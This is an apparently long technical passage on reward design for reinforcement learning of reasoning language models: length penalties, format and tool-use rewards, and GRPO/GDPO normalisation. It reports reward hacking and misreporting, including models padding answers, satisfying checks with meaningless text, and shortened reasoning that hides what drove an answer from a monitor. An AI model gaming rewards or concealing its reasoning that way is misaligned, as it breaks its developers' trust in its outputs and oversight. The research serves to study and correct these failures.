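*Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a model with a trillion parameters, reports that responses kept growing under a loss that weights all tokens equally. Responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, but the reward differed only marginally. The paper attributes the growth to the loss giving long sequences more credit. That explanation seems incomplete, because the loss also penalizes long wrong answers more, and summing the loss over tokens gives the correct gradient for a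 reward that ignores length. A simpler possibility is that extra tokens helped slightly and were not penalized.

Engineers can plot the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately. If only the wrong responses are getting longer, the engineers should check how the code averages the loss before adding a length penalty.

### What shorter answers cost in accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems. Training took only 100 steps. The larger model's results show modest losses:

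| Test | α | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.1 | about 4,000 | about 2,800 | 1 point |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | about 14,000 | about 9,000 | 2 points |

AIME has 30 problems, and the team sampled 10 answers to each, so a loss of 2 points is about 6 answers out of 300. Training without a penalty also shortened the responses, so part of the saving in the table doesn't come from the length term. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME. The comparison within each prompt should have this effect, since easy problems have more unnecessary text to remove.

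At α = 0.4, accuracy fell further. The responses shortened very quickly, and Arora and Zanette suspect the model had no time to adapt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, the usual practice, can magnify a small penalty, and they left that step out.

Some models become more accurate when their answers get shorter. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with different length penalties and strengths. For many combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with a length penalty and responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty and with responses averaging over 12,000. The pattern also appeared on programming tests. But Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best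 penalised run.

To find out why longer answers did worse, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. It was correct more often as responses got longer, even where average accuracy fell, because more of the individual answers differed from it. A product that shows users a single answer may therefore do best with moderate-length responses, while one that takes a majority vote over many answers may benefit from a weaker length penalty.

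The best Qwen3-4B-Base run used a penalty that grows with the model's success rate on the problem:

R = C − βn × max(accuracy, 1/G)

G is the number of responses in the group. In our example, with β at 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a model that always guesses is right half the time, so the penalty applies at half strength. A careful response then earns 0.60 on average and a guess 0.475, so training favours careful work. Once the model always works carefully, the penalty rises to 90% of its full strength, and a guess earns more than a careful response, 0.455 against 0.36. With large groups, training should settle where the two strategies earn the same, which happens when the model works carefully about 57% of the time and is right 73% of the time. The penalty prevents complete collapse into guessing, but accuracy is still 17 points below the 90% the model would reach by always working carefully.

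*DLER* (2025) gives less reason to expect gains in accuracy and brevity together. With an improved training recipe, different length penalties moved a 7-billion-parameter model along the same trade-off between the two. Simply cutting responses off matched or beat more elaborate formulas, which suggests trying a cut-off before designing a complicated length term. These findings may be compatible with Nohara and colleagues' result if the DLER runs, which had target lengths such as 4,000 tokens, were already on the short side of the peak.

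A correlation between length and errors is weak evidence that shortening responses would reduce errors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong on six mathematics tests, even when they finished well before the length limit. But hard problems cause both long responses and errors, so making the same model write less on those problems might not make it more accurate.

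The point at which an evaluation measures accuracy also matters. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba tested the effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss models in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026). Completed reasoning at low or medium effort gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning stopped at the same length. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from finishing sooner, and high effort could reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish. The experiments didn't involve a length penalty, but a model trained with one can also look more accurate at a fixed limit because it finishes sooner. A team should report accuracy both at a fixed token limit and after the model has finished.

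### Starting the penalty late

Early in training, a length penalty can stop a model from discovering a longer method that works. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a "lazy" penalty. It applies only to correct responses that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, and only once training accuracy is improving steadily. On logic problems, it reduced response length by 40% and raised performance by 14 points. In mathematics, it reduced length by 33% and preserved performance. The lengths are averages over training steps, so these reductions describe responses during training, not the finished model's answers.

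The delay lets the model learn to work carefully first, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing so once the penalty starts. If one guess in the group is right, the shortest correct response is 500 tokens long, and every careful response may exceed that length by more than the margin. As before, the outcome then depends on the size of the penalty.

*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies the length penalty only when the share of correct responses in a group reaches a threshold, and strengthens it as accuracy rises further. With a threshold of 80%, a model that starts guessing in our example soon drops below it. The penalty then switches off, and careful work again earns 0.9 against 0.5 for guessing. The threshold acts as an accuracy target, which may be easier to choose than a penalty per token. This method doesn't shorten responses to problems where the model never reaches the threshold.

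### Repairing a metric that rewards extra words

Like How2Everything's judge, some quality scores favour long answers by mistake. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *AffectGPT-RL* when they trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The accuracy score ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower it and might match one of the correct labels. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

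The team multiplied the score by a factor that shrinks when the model lists more words than the reference answer. The three versions of this factor are as follows, where m is the number of words the model lists, k is the number in the reference, and m is greater than k.

| Factor | With m = 12 and k = 4 | Test score | Long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
| log k / log m | 0.56 | 68.05 | No |
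| k / m | 0.33 | 67.79 | No |
| 1 / (m − k + 1) | 0.11 | 67.60 | No |

All three factors stopped the padding, and each lowered the test score by less than 1 point. The test used the same flawed metric, so some of that drop was probably not a loss of real accuracy. Lian and colleagues rejected the last version because it made the reward deteriorate during training. The logarithmic version looks the mildest, but when the reference is a single word, a two-word prediction earns nothing even if one of the words is right, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

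A length term can also correct a bias in preference data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scored several responses to each prompt, subtracted α times the length from each score, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one for further training. It chose the α that made the winning and losing responses equally long on average. This gives engineers a definite way to set the weight, but it assumes that better answers shouldn't be longer. If users do prefer more detail, the correction removes some of that preference too. As with How2Everything, human review would help distinguish bias from preference.

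### Shortcuts outside the training task

A model trained to be brief on mathematics may also be brief on other subjects. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained only on mathematics and found that responses also became shorter in science, programming and other areas, with little loss of accuracy. But average accuracy can hide tasks where brevity changes the model's method.

Counting spelling mistakes is one such task. Given a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, Qwen3-4B normally checked it word by word and gave the right count 94% of the time. After 100 training steps on mathematics with a gated penalty at α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its errors, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Telling the model to think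 step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so it could still check that way but did so less often.

A version of the same model trained more heavily for brevity took a different shortcut when asked to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. It often stopped after making the change and left out the unchanged code that followed. When the later code also needed changes, the model included it and performance recovered. Another language model couldn't tell from the reasoning when code would be missing. Engineers should therefore check that the finished output is complete, because a model may not mention a shortcut in its reasoning.

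A model can also stop reasoning when there is no length penalty. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to choose the better of two research ideas, with a reward for the final answer and the format. Late in training, the responses became very long and the reward collapsed. The output then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the answer, and the reward recovered. The right choice between two options is easy to guess, so a reward based on that choice does little to preserve the reasoning behind it.

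### Whether shortened reasoning still shows what drove the answer

Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, and a length penalty might remove the part they need. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning less informative and confirmed this in toy tasks. Experiments with larger models have given mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

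Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with a cut-off, three target lengths and Kimi's comparison within groups. They first tested whether reading the reasoning on one case helped other models predict the trained model's answer to a similar case. The measure was

(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the reasoning adds 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, a gain of 30%. Training for brevity lowered this gain in 11 of 15 settings. When Olmo3-7B was trained with a target length, its gain fell from 38.4% to about 21% as its reasoning became 70% shorter. But Qwen3-8B's gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1% after Kimi's penalty shortened its reasoning by 65%.

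Most of the losses came from models answering the same question less consistently, and no explanation could make those inconsistent answers predictable. On one diabetes task, blood glucose was still given as the main factor in Olmo3-7B's reasoning, but the model's answers no longer varied reliably with glucose.

The team also added content to the prompt that could sway the answer, and asked another language model, the monitor, to detect this influence from the reasoning. The monitor detected when an answer had shifted to suit the user's views, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. It did worse with misleading cues in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. For Qwen3-4B with a 512-token target, the monitor's score, which combines hits and false alarms, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened reasoning left out the cue, and some presented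 it as support for a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds.

After training with a gated penalty, Qwen3-4B and two other models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were more likely to write that they had relied on a hint. In these tests, a multiple-choice question includes a suggested answer, such as a professor's opinion, and only cases where the model switches to that answer are counted. Treating every mention of the hint as honest gives quite different rates from counting only reasoning that states the hint's influence, because a model can mention the professor and then write that it reasoned independently.

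| What the test measures | Penalty | After shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers to similar cases | Cut-off, target or group comparison | Worse in 11 of 15 settings |
| Detecting the user's influence | Same | Nearly unchanged |
| Detecting a misleading medical cue | Same | Slightly worse, much worse at the shortest target |
| Admitting reliance on a hint | Gated, relative to the group | Better |

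These results can all be right, because the tests measured different things. Admitting the use of a hint takes one sentence, while predicting the next answer requires the model to behave consistently. The penalties also differed, so the table doesn't show whether the penalty or the test caused the different results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but it varied the amount of reasoning rather than training the models with a length penalty.

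For medical cues, the monitor's performance fell more when training had shortened the reasoning more relative to the original model. Absolute length predicted the drop poorly. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B with a cut-off, yet the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo and 0.83 on Qwen. A minimum length in tokens wouldn't have caught this failure, so a developer who relies on a monitor should plant known influences in test prompts and compare detection before and after training.

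## Setting format, language and tool-use rewards

Developers also reward the form of a response, because a program or a person has to read it. A checker has to find the answer in the text before comparing it with an answer key, and a person can't follow reasoning that drifts into a language they don't know. When a model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, a missing bracket can stop the call from running. Meeting these requirements is usually much easier than solving the problem, and a wrong answer can meet all of them.

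### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes how the team trained the first one, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and in mathematics the answer had to appear in a specified form, such as in a box. The model also received a format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. The team added the two rewards with equal weight.

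If each reward is 0 or 1, a right answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags both earn 1. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so this tie evidently did little harm. Tags are probably so easy to learn that nearly every response soon had them, and a reward that every response receives cancels out of the group-relative advantages.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For the next model, R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

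words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested this term on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. Adding the term kept the language consistent and mathematics scores comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower. The team accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer text they can read.

The test model had already learned from the same curated examples as R1, but it still mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, as the stage that teaches formatting. Starting there is sensible, but DeepSeek's result suggests that later training can weaken a habit if the reward doesn't reinforce it.

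A model can raise its language reward by padding its answer with words in the target language. If 80 of 100 words are in English, the reward is 0.8, and another 100 English words raise it to 0.9. Several such terms added together can also outweigh correctness. Suppose accuracy, format and language are each worth up to 1. A right answer that lacks tags and is half in the wrong language earns 1.5, while a wrong answer with tags and entirely in the right language earns 2.

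### Three ways to pay for format

Let C be 1 for a right answer and F be 1 for a well-formed response, with both 0 otherwise. A developer can add a bonus for good format, reward correctness only when the format is good, or subtract a penalty for bad format. The table uses 0.2 for both the bonus and the penalty.

| Design | Right, well formed | Right, badly formed | Wrong, well formed | Wrong, badly formed |
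|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: C + 0.2F | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Condition: C × F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty: C − 0.2(1 − F) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The bonus rewards wrong answers if they are well formed, which the condition does not. The penalty gives wrong answers no positive reward, but it produces the same GRPO updates as the bonus, because each reward is exactly 0.2 lower and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Both therefore favour well-formed wrong answers over badly formed ones. The choice between bonus and penalty does matter for an agent that receives the term at every step, as with survival bonuses and step costs.

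A developer who wants to penalize format errors without ranking wrong answers by format can apply the penalty only to right answers. A right answer then earns 1 with good format and 0.8 with bad format, while a wrong answer earns 0 in either format.

The bonus and penalty rows assume that the checker can parse a badly formatted answer. If it looks only inside a box, a correct answer outside the box gets C = 0. The correctness reward then already rewards using the box, so a separate bonus is useful mainly for getting the model to start using it.

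Whether the correct format is a condition for any reward or earns a separate bonus can matter early in training. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and uses the required format 5% of the time, independently. If the format is a condition, only 1.5% of responses are rewarded, and only about 21% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded response. With a bonus and a checker that reads any layout, almost every group contains both right and wrong answers to learn from. Training on a few supervised examples of the format can solve the same problem, after which the condition works well.

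The designs also differ when the format makes the task harder. Suppose a strict layout lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%. With a bonus of 0.05, the model gets more reward by ignoring the layout (0.70 against 0.65), but with a bonus of 0.2, it gets more by using it (0.80 against 0.70). If the reward is conditional on the format, the model always has to use the layout, which is right if the software reading the output can't use any other.

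### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model could improve if the reward contained no information about which answers were right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
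|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under every reward except the coin toss. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded for format, for wrong answers or by coin toss. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

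Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to write the program's output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code to around 90% or higher. On average across rewards, problems where the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

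Starting every Qwen response with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. When the format reward required a boxed expression and no Python, it stopped improving Qwen. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which was less accurate with code than without it, improved by 8.9 points under the same reward. On these problems, the format reward seems to have helped Qwen mainly by making code more common.

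Coin-toss rewards can favour code even though the average advantage of any response is zero. In their revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. A token with probability 0.9 would stop at 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping doesn't block its increases. Random updates can therefore push the model towards what it already tends to write. Training without clipping didn't reliably reproduce the gain, although some random seeds improved by chance.

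### Objections and later tests

Another explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for, is that the model was remembering test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, summarises that paper's evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and proposes which layers of the network are responsible. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025 are consistent with this explanation. Rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points on those problems, which were written after the models' training data ended.

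*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to matter. It also argues that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their responses are wrong, and it reports gains outside the Qwen family.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that neither memorisation nor the quality of the responses fully explains the effect. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more task-focused data had begun. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

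The results varied widely between runs. With responses from the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. A single impressive run is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Some of the gain with the instruction could have come from learning where to put the answer, because the instruction also specified that.

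In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They found that many of the papers had underestimated the model's accuracy before training. If a poor prompt or a strict answer format lowers the starting score, training can appear to improve reasoning when the model has only learned to handle that prompt or format.

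The cause is still in dispute, but a rising score in a model trained with a format reward doesn't show that the reward taught the model to solve problems. A useful control is to train the same model with the format reward alone or with random rewards, using several seeds, and to repeat the comparison on another model family.

### Better answers or easier extraction

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain came from answers being easier to find. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and scored the same saved outputs with different answer extractors, the programs that pick out the final answer.

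In one example, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with the correct option in an ordinary sentence, while the trained version put the same option in a box. Across 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxes. It was 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor, which accepted answers in boxes or in the text. With a public extractor that read still more kinds of text, it was 1.0 point.

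Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's. After pooling the comparisons, Lyu attributed 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors to format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key.

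The share was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. That base model already boxed its answers when asked. On free-form mathematics, the smaller models also boxed nearly all their answers before and after training, so the box-only extractors showed almost no false gain. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the format reward worked mainly through code on MATH-500. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to tests they weren't written for, so his 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results.

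Teams can run the same check with little extra work. They can save the outputs from before and after training, score both sets with a second extractor that reads answers in several forms, and report how often each extractor finds an answer. If most of the gain disappears under the second extractor, the model has learned the layout that the original extractor can read.

### Following the format and neglecting the request

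Rewarding a checkable instruction can harm quality more when the reward measures nothing else about the response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, and it passed the check by writing "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Judges gave this response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's response to the same request without the constraint.

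The team then trained five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the share of constraints satisfied as the only task reward. They compared this with their correction, CALIF.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF estimates whether a response still addresses the request by measuring how likely the untrained model would be to write it if it had seen the request without the constraints. Let ℓ be the average log probability per token under that model. Before training, the team samples one response with the constraints and one without, and calculates ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ for them in the same way. With v as the constraint reward, the usual case, where ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, works as follows:

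| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | v |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1 if v is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.8 and ℓ₁ is −1.2. A response that meets every constraint receives a reward of 1 at −5.9, 1.1 at −1.5 and 0 at −0.7. The upper limit prevents another exploit. When Yoon and colleagues simply increased the reward with likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B wrote long, repetitive responses, because repeated text is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Removing the lower limit also reduced quality, to 2.16.

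A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. At β = 0.05, it kept the same model's quality at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 with a quality of 4.01. The penalty also discourages changes the model needs to make to follow the constraints, while CALIF lets the model change freely within a range.

The language models that assign the quality scores may prefer longer text, and the constraint reward had cut Qwen3-1.7B's responses to 152 tokens. A preference for length can't fully explain the scores, though, because the long, repetitive responses scored even lower. CALIF also gives up more than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction. Constraints are easier to meet when the model ignores the request, so some of that improvement probably came from responses like the five numbers.

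CALIF still doesn't check whether a response is true or useful. A team with the resources to run a judge can give the bonus for a good quality score instead. In the CALIF comparison, judge rewards usually produced higher quality on the original benchmark, but CALIF did better on most measures overall and needed no extra model.

### Paying for tool calls

*Spurious Rewards* also includes a reward for the appearance of tool use, which gave a response 1 if it contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its solutions. Accuracy improved for the Qwen2.5-Math models, but other models showed limited improvement. When a prompt made Qwen2.5-7B begin with Python, its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 22.2%.

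A bonus for calling a real tool creates a similar incentive. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time, with or without a search. A bonus of 0.1 for searching would then raise its average reward, even if irrelevant results lowered its accuracy by 9 points. Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't solve this, since the average reward at equal accuracy is still 0.95 × 1.1 ≈ 1.05 with a search and 0.95 without one.

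Penalizing malformed tool calls avoids rewarding needless ones, but it can make the model stop using the tool. If 40% of its calls are malformed and each malformed call carries a penalty of 0.5, a call lowers the reward by 0.2 on average. If a correct answer earns 1, calling the tool then increases the expected reward only when it raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that writes malformed calls early in training may stop calling the tool before it learns to write valid ones.

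It is usually safer to teach the call format with supervised examples, return an ordinary error message when a call fails, and let the model learn from the correctness reward when the tool is worth using. If calls take time or money, the developer can subtract a matching penalty from the reward. A temporary bonus for calls may still help a model that never tries the tool, but the developer should compare accuracy and call rates on questions that need the tool and questions that don't.

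### When to stop paying

A format bonus carries little information once nearly every response complies. If 99% of responses are well formed, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no format errors, so the bonus cancels in those groups. In the other groups, the bonus can still affect the update, especially when all the answers are wrong.

The developer can remove the term if something else supports the behaviour. If the checker reads only boxed answers, the correctness reward will keep the model boxing them. Nothing else in DeepSeek's reward encouraged the model to reason in a consistent language, and consistency declined without its own term. A developer can lower the bonus to zero once compliance stays near 99%, keep measuring compliance, and restore the bonus if compliance falls.

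A reward based on a proportion needs different treatment because responses rarely all receive the same value. Two correct solutions might be 97% and 99% in the target language, perhaps only because one includes a place name or technical term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn that gap into a large advantage. Giving the full language reward to every response above a threshold, such as 95%, prevents this while still penalizing responses that switch languages.

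## Combining the terms and finding which one drives the behaviour

Suppose a developer combines three of the terms discussed so far: a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a bonus of 0.1 for good format, and a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. A term cancels out of GRPO's advantages when every response in the group earns the same amount from it. If all the responses are correct, differences in format and length determine which ones become more likely, even though correctness has ten times the weight of format and far more than length.

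### Two groups of four

Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly four times, and small length penalties leave rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. On a hard prompt, all four answers are wrong, but one earns the format bonus. The table compares the GRPO advantages for these two groups and two others.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, small length charges | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
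| All wrong, one format bonus | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One correct answer, no other terms | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Three correct, small length charges | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | +0.60, +0.58, +0.55, −1.73 |

In the all-correct group, the longest answer gets an advantage of −1.34, so training makes a correct answer less likely. The well-formed wrong answer gets +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The same length penalties have little effect in the last group, where an extra penalty of 0.01 lowers the advantage by about 0.02, compared with 0.89 when every answer is correct.

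Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the size of the group, however small the original reward differences were. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, gives this calculation for right and wrong answers, but it holds for any rewards that are not all equal. A group of four answers that differ only in length therefore affects training as strongly as a group with two right and two wrong answers.

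As a model improves, it answers more of its training prompts correctly on every attempt, so the reward for brevity can have a growing influence late in training. On prompts that are still too hard, the model can learn to write wrong answers in the correct format.

Lowering the weight doesn't help much, just as a smaller β didn't weaken the KL penalty in an all-wrong group. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the general formula. Suppose all the responses in a group earn the same main reward, and response i also earns λb_i from a small term with weight λ. Its advantage is

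A_i = (b_i − b̄) / (s_b + ε/λ)

b̄ and s_b are the mean and standard deviation of b within the group, and ε is a constant, 10⁻⁶ in their code, that prevents division by zero. If s_b is 0.1, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.001 changes the advantages by only about 1%, so λ has to be almost zero before the term's effect shrinks much.

This amplification can help if the small term carries information. Gwak and Ritter's term favoured responses whose word-by-word uncertainty followed a particular pattern. The term could change a reward by at most 0.05, while a response earned 1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 for disagreeing. Adding the term raised a small model's average accuracy on four tests by 2.08 points.

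Correct answers can get negative advantages even without the division. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct answer's advantage turns negative once its length penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 1 − p. With 15 of 16 answers correct, that margin is 0.0625. At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer reaches it by being only 625 tokens longer than average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets the penalty so that a correct answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage, but it doesn't try to protect every correct answer in such groups.

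Normalisation can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated how a diversity bonus would split a model's probability between two answers. In groups of four, one answer's share would be 0.875 without the division step in normalisation and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division step settled at 0.695.

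### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with adding the rewards first. Suppose two rollouts can each earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point, their GRPO advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second earns both points, so GRPO gives it no more credit for earning two points than for earning one. These advantages are smaller in magnitude than those in the table above because the paper divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation.

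GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = w₁ (r₁,ᵢ − mean₁)/std₁ + w₂ (r₂,ᵢ − mean₂)/std₂ + …

A rollout that earns both points now gets +1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, extends the argument to graded scores. Under GRPO, a caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for coverage gets the same advantage as one with those scores swapped, because only the total counts. This is the right result if the weights express exactly what the developer wants. GDPO's extra detail is useful when the developer doubts that the weights are that exact.

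Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on calling software tools. A response earned 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for calling the right tools with the right inputs. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
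| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

The 0% result is a reason not to simply drop the division. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Another possible reason is that dropping the division removed its amplification of the format reward in groups where correctness barely varied. That amplification rewards well-formed wrong answers, but it may also be how a model learns a format it rarely produces.

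The mathematics experiments gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME 2024 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Gated" means only correct answers could earn the length reward.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
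| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| 7 billion | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| | GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| | GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ungated reward, the smaller model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. The two were closer on easier tests, where GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

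Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. Under GRPO, the weights also cancel in unanimous groups, which probably contributed. Gating worked better, and the gated GDPO run was the only one to beat the original model's AIME accuracy.

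### How separate normalisation enlarges a trivial term

GDPO does not solve the problem of the two groups of four. If every answer is correct, the correctness part is zero and the normalised length penalties again run from +1.34 to −1.34. GDPO can also make a small term important where it would have had little effect under GRPO, such as in a group with two right answers, two wrong answers and length penalties from 0 to 0.03.

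| Answer | Length charge | GRPO | Separate, equal weights | Separate, length weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.03 | +0.99 | −0.34 | +0.87 |
| Right | 0.02 | +1.01 | +0.55 | +0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | −1.01 | −0.55 | −0.96 |
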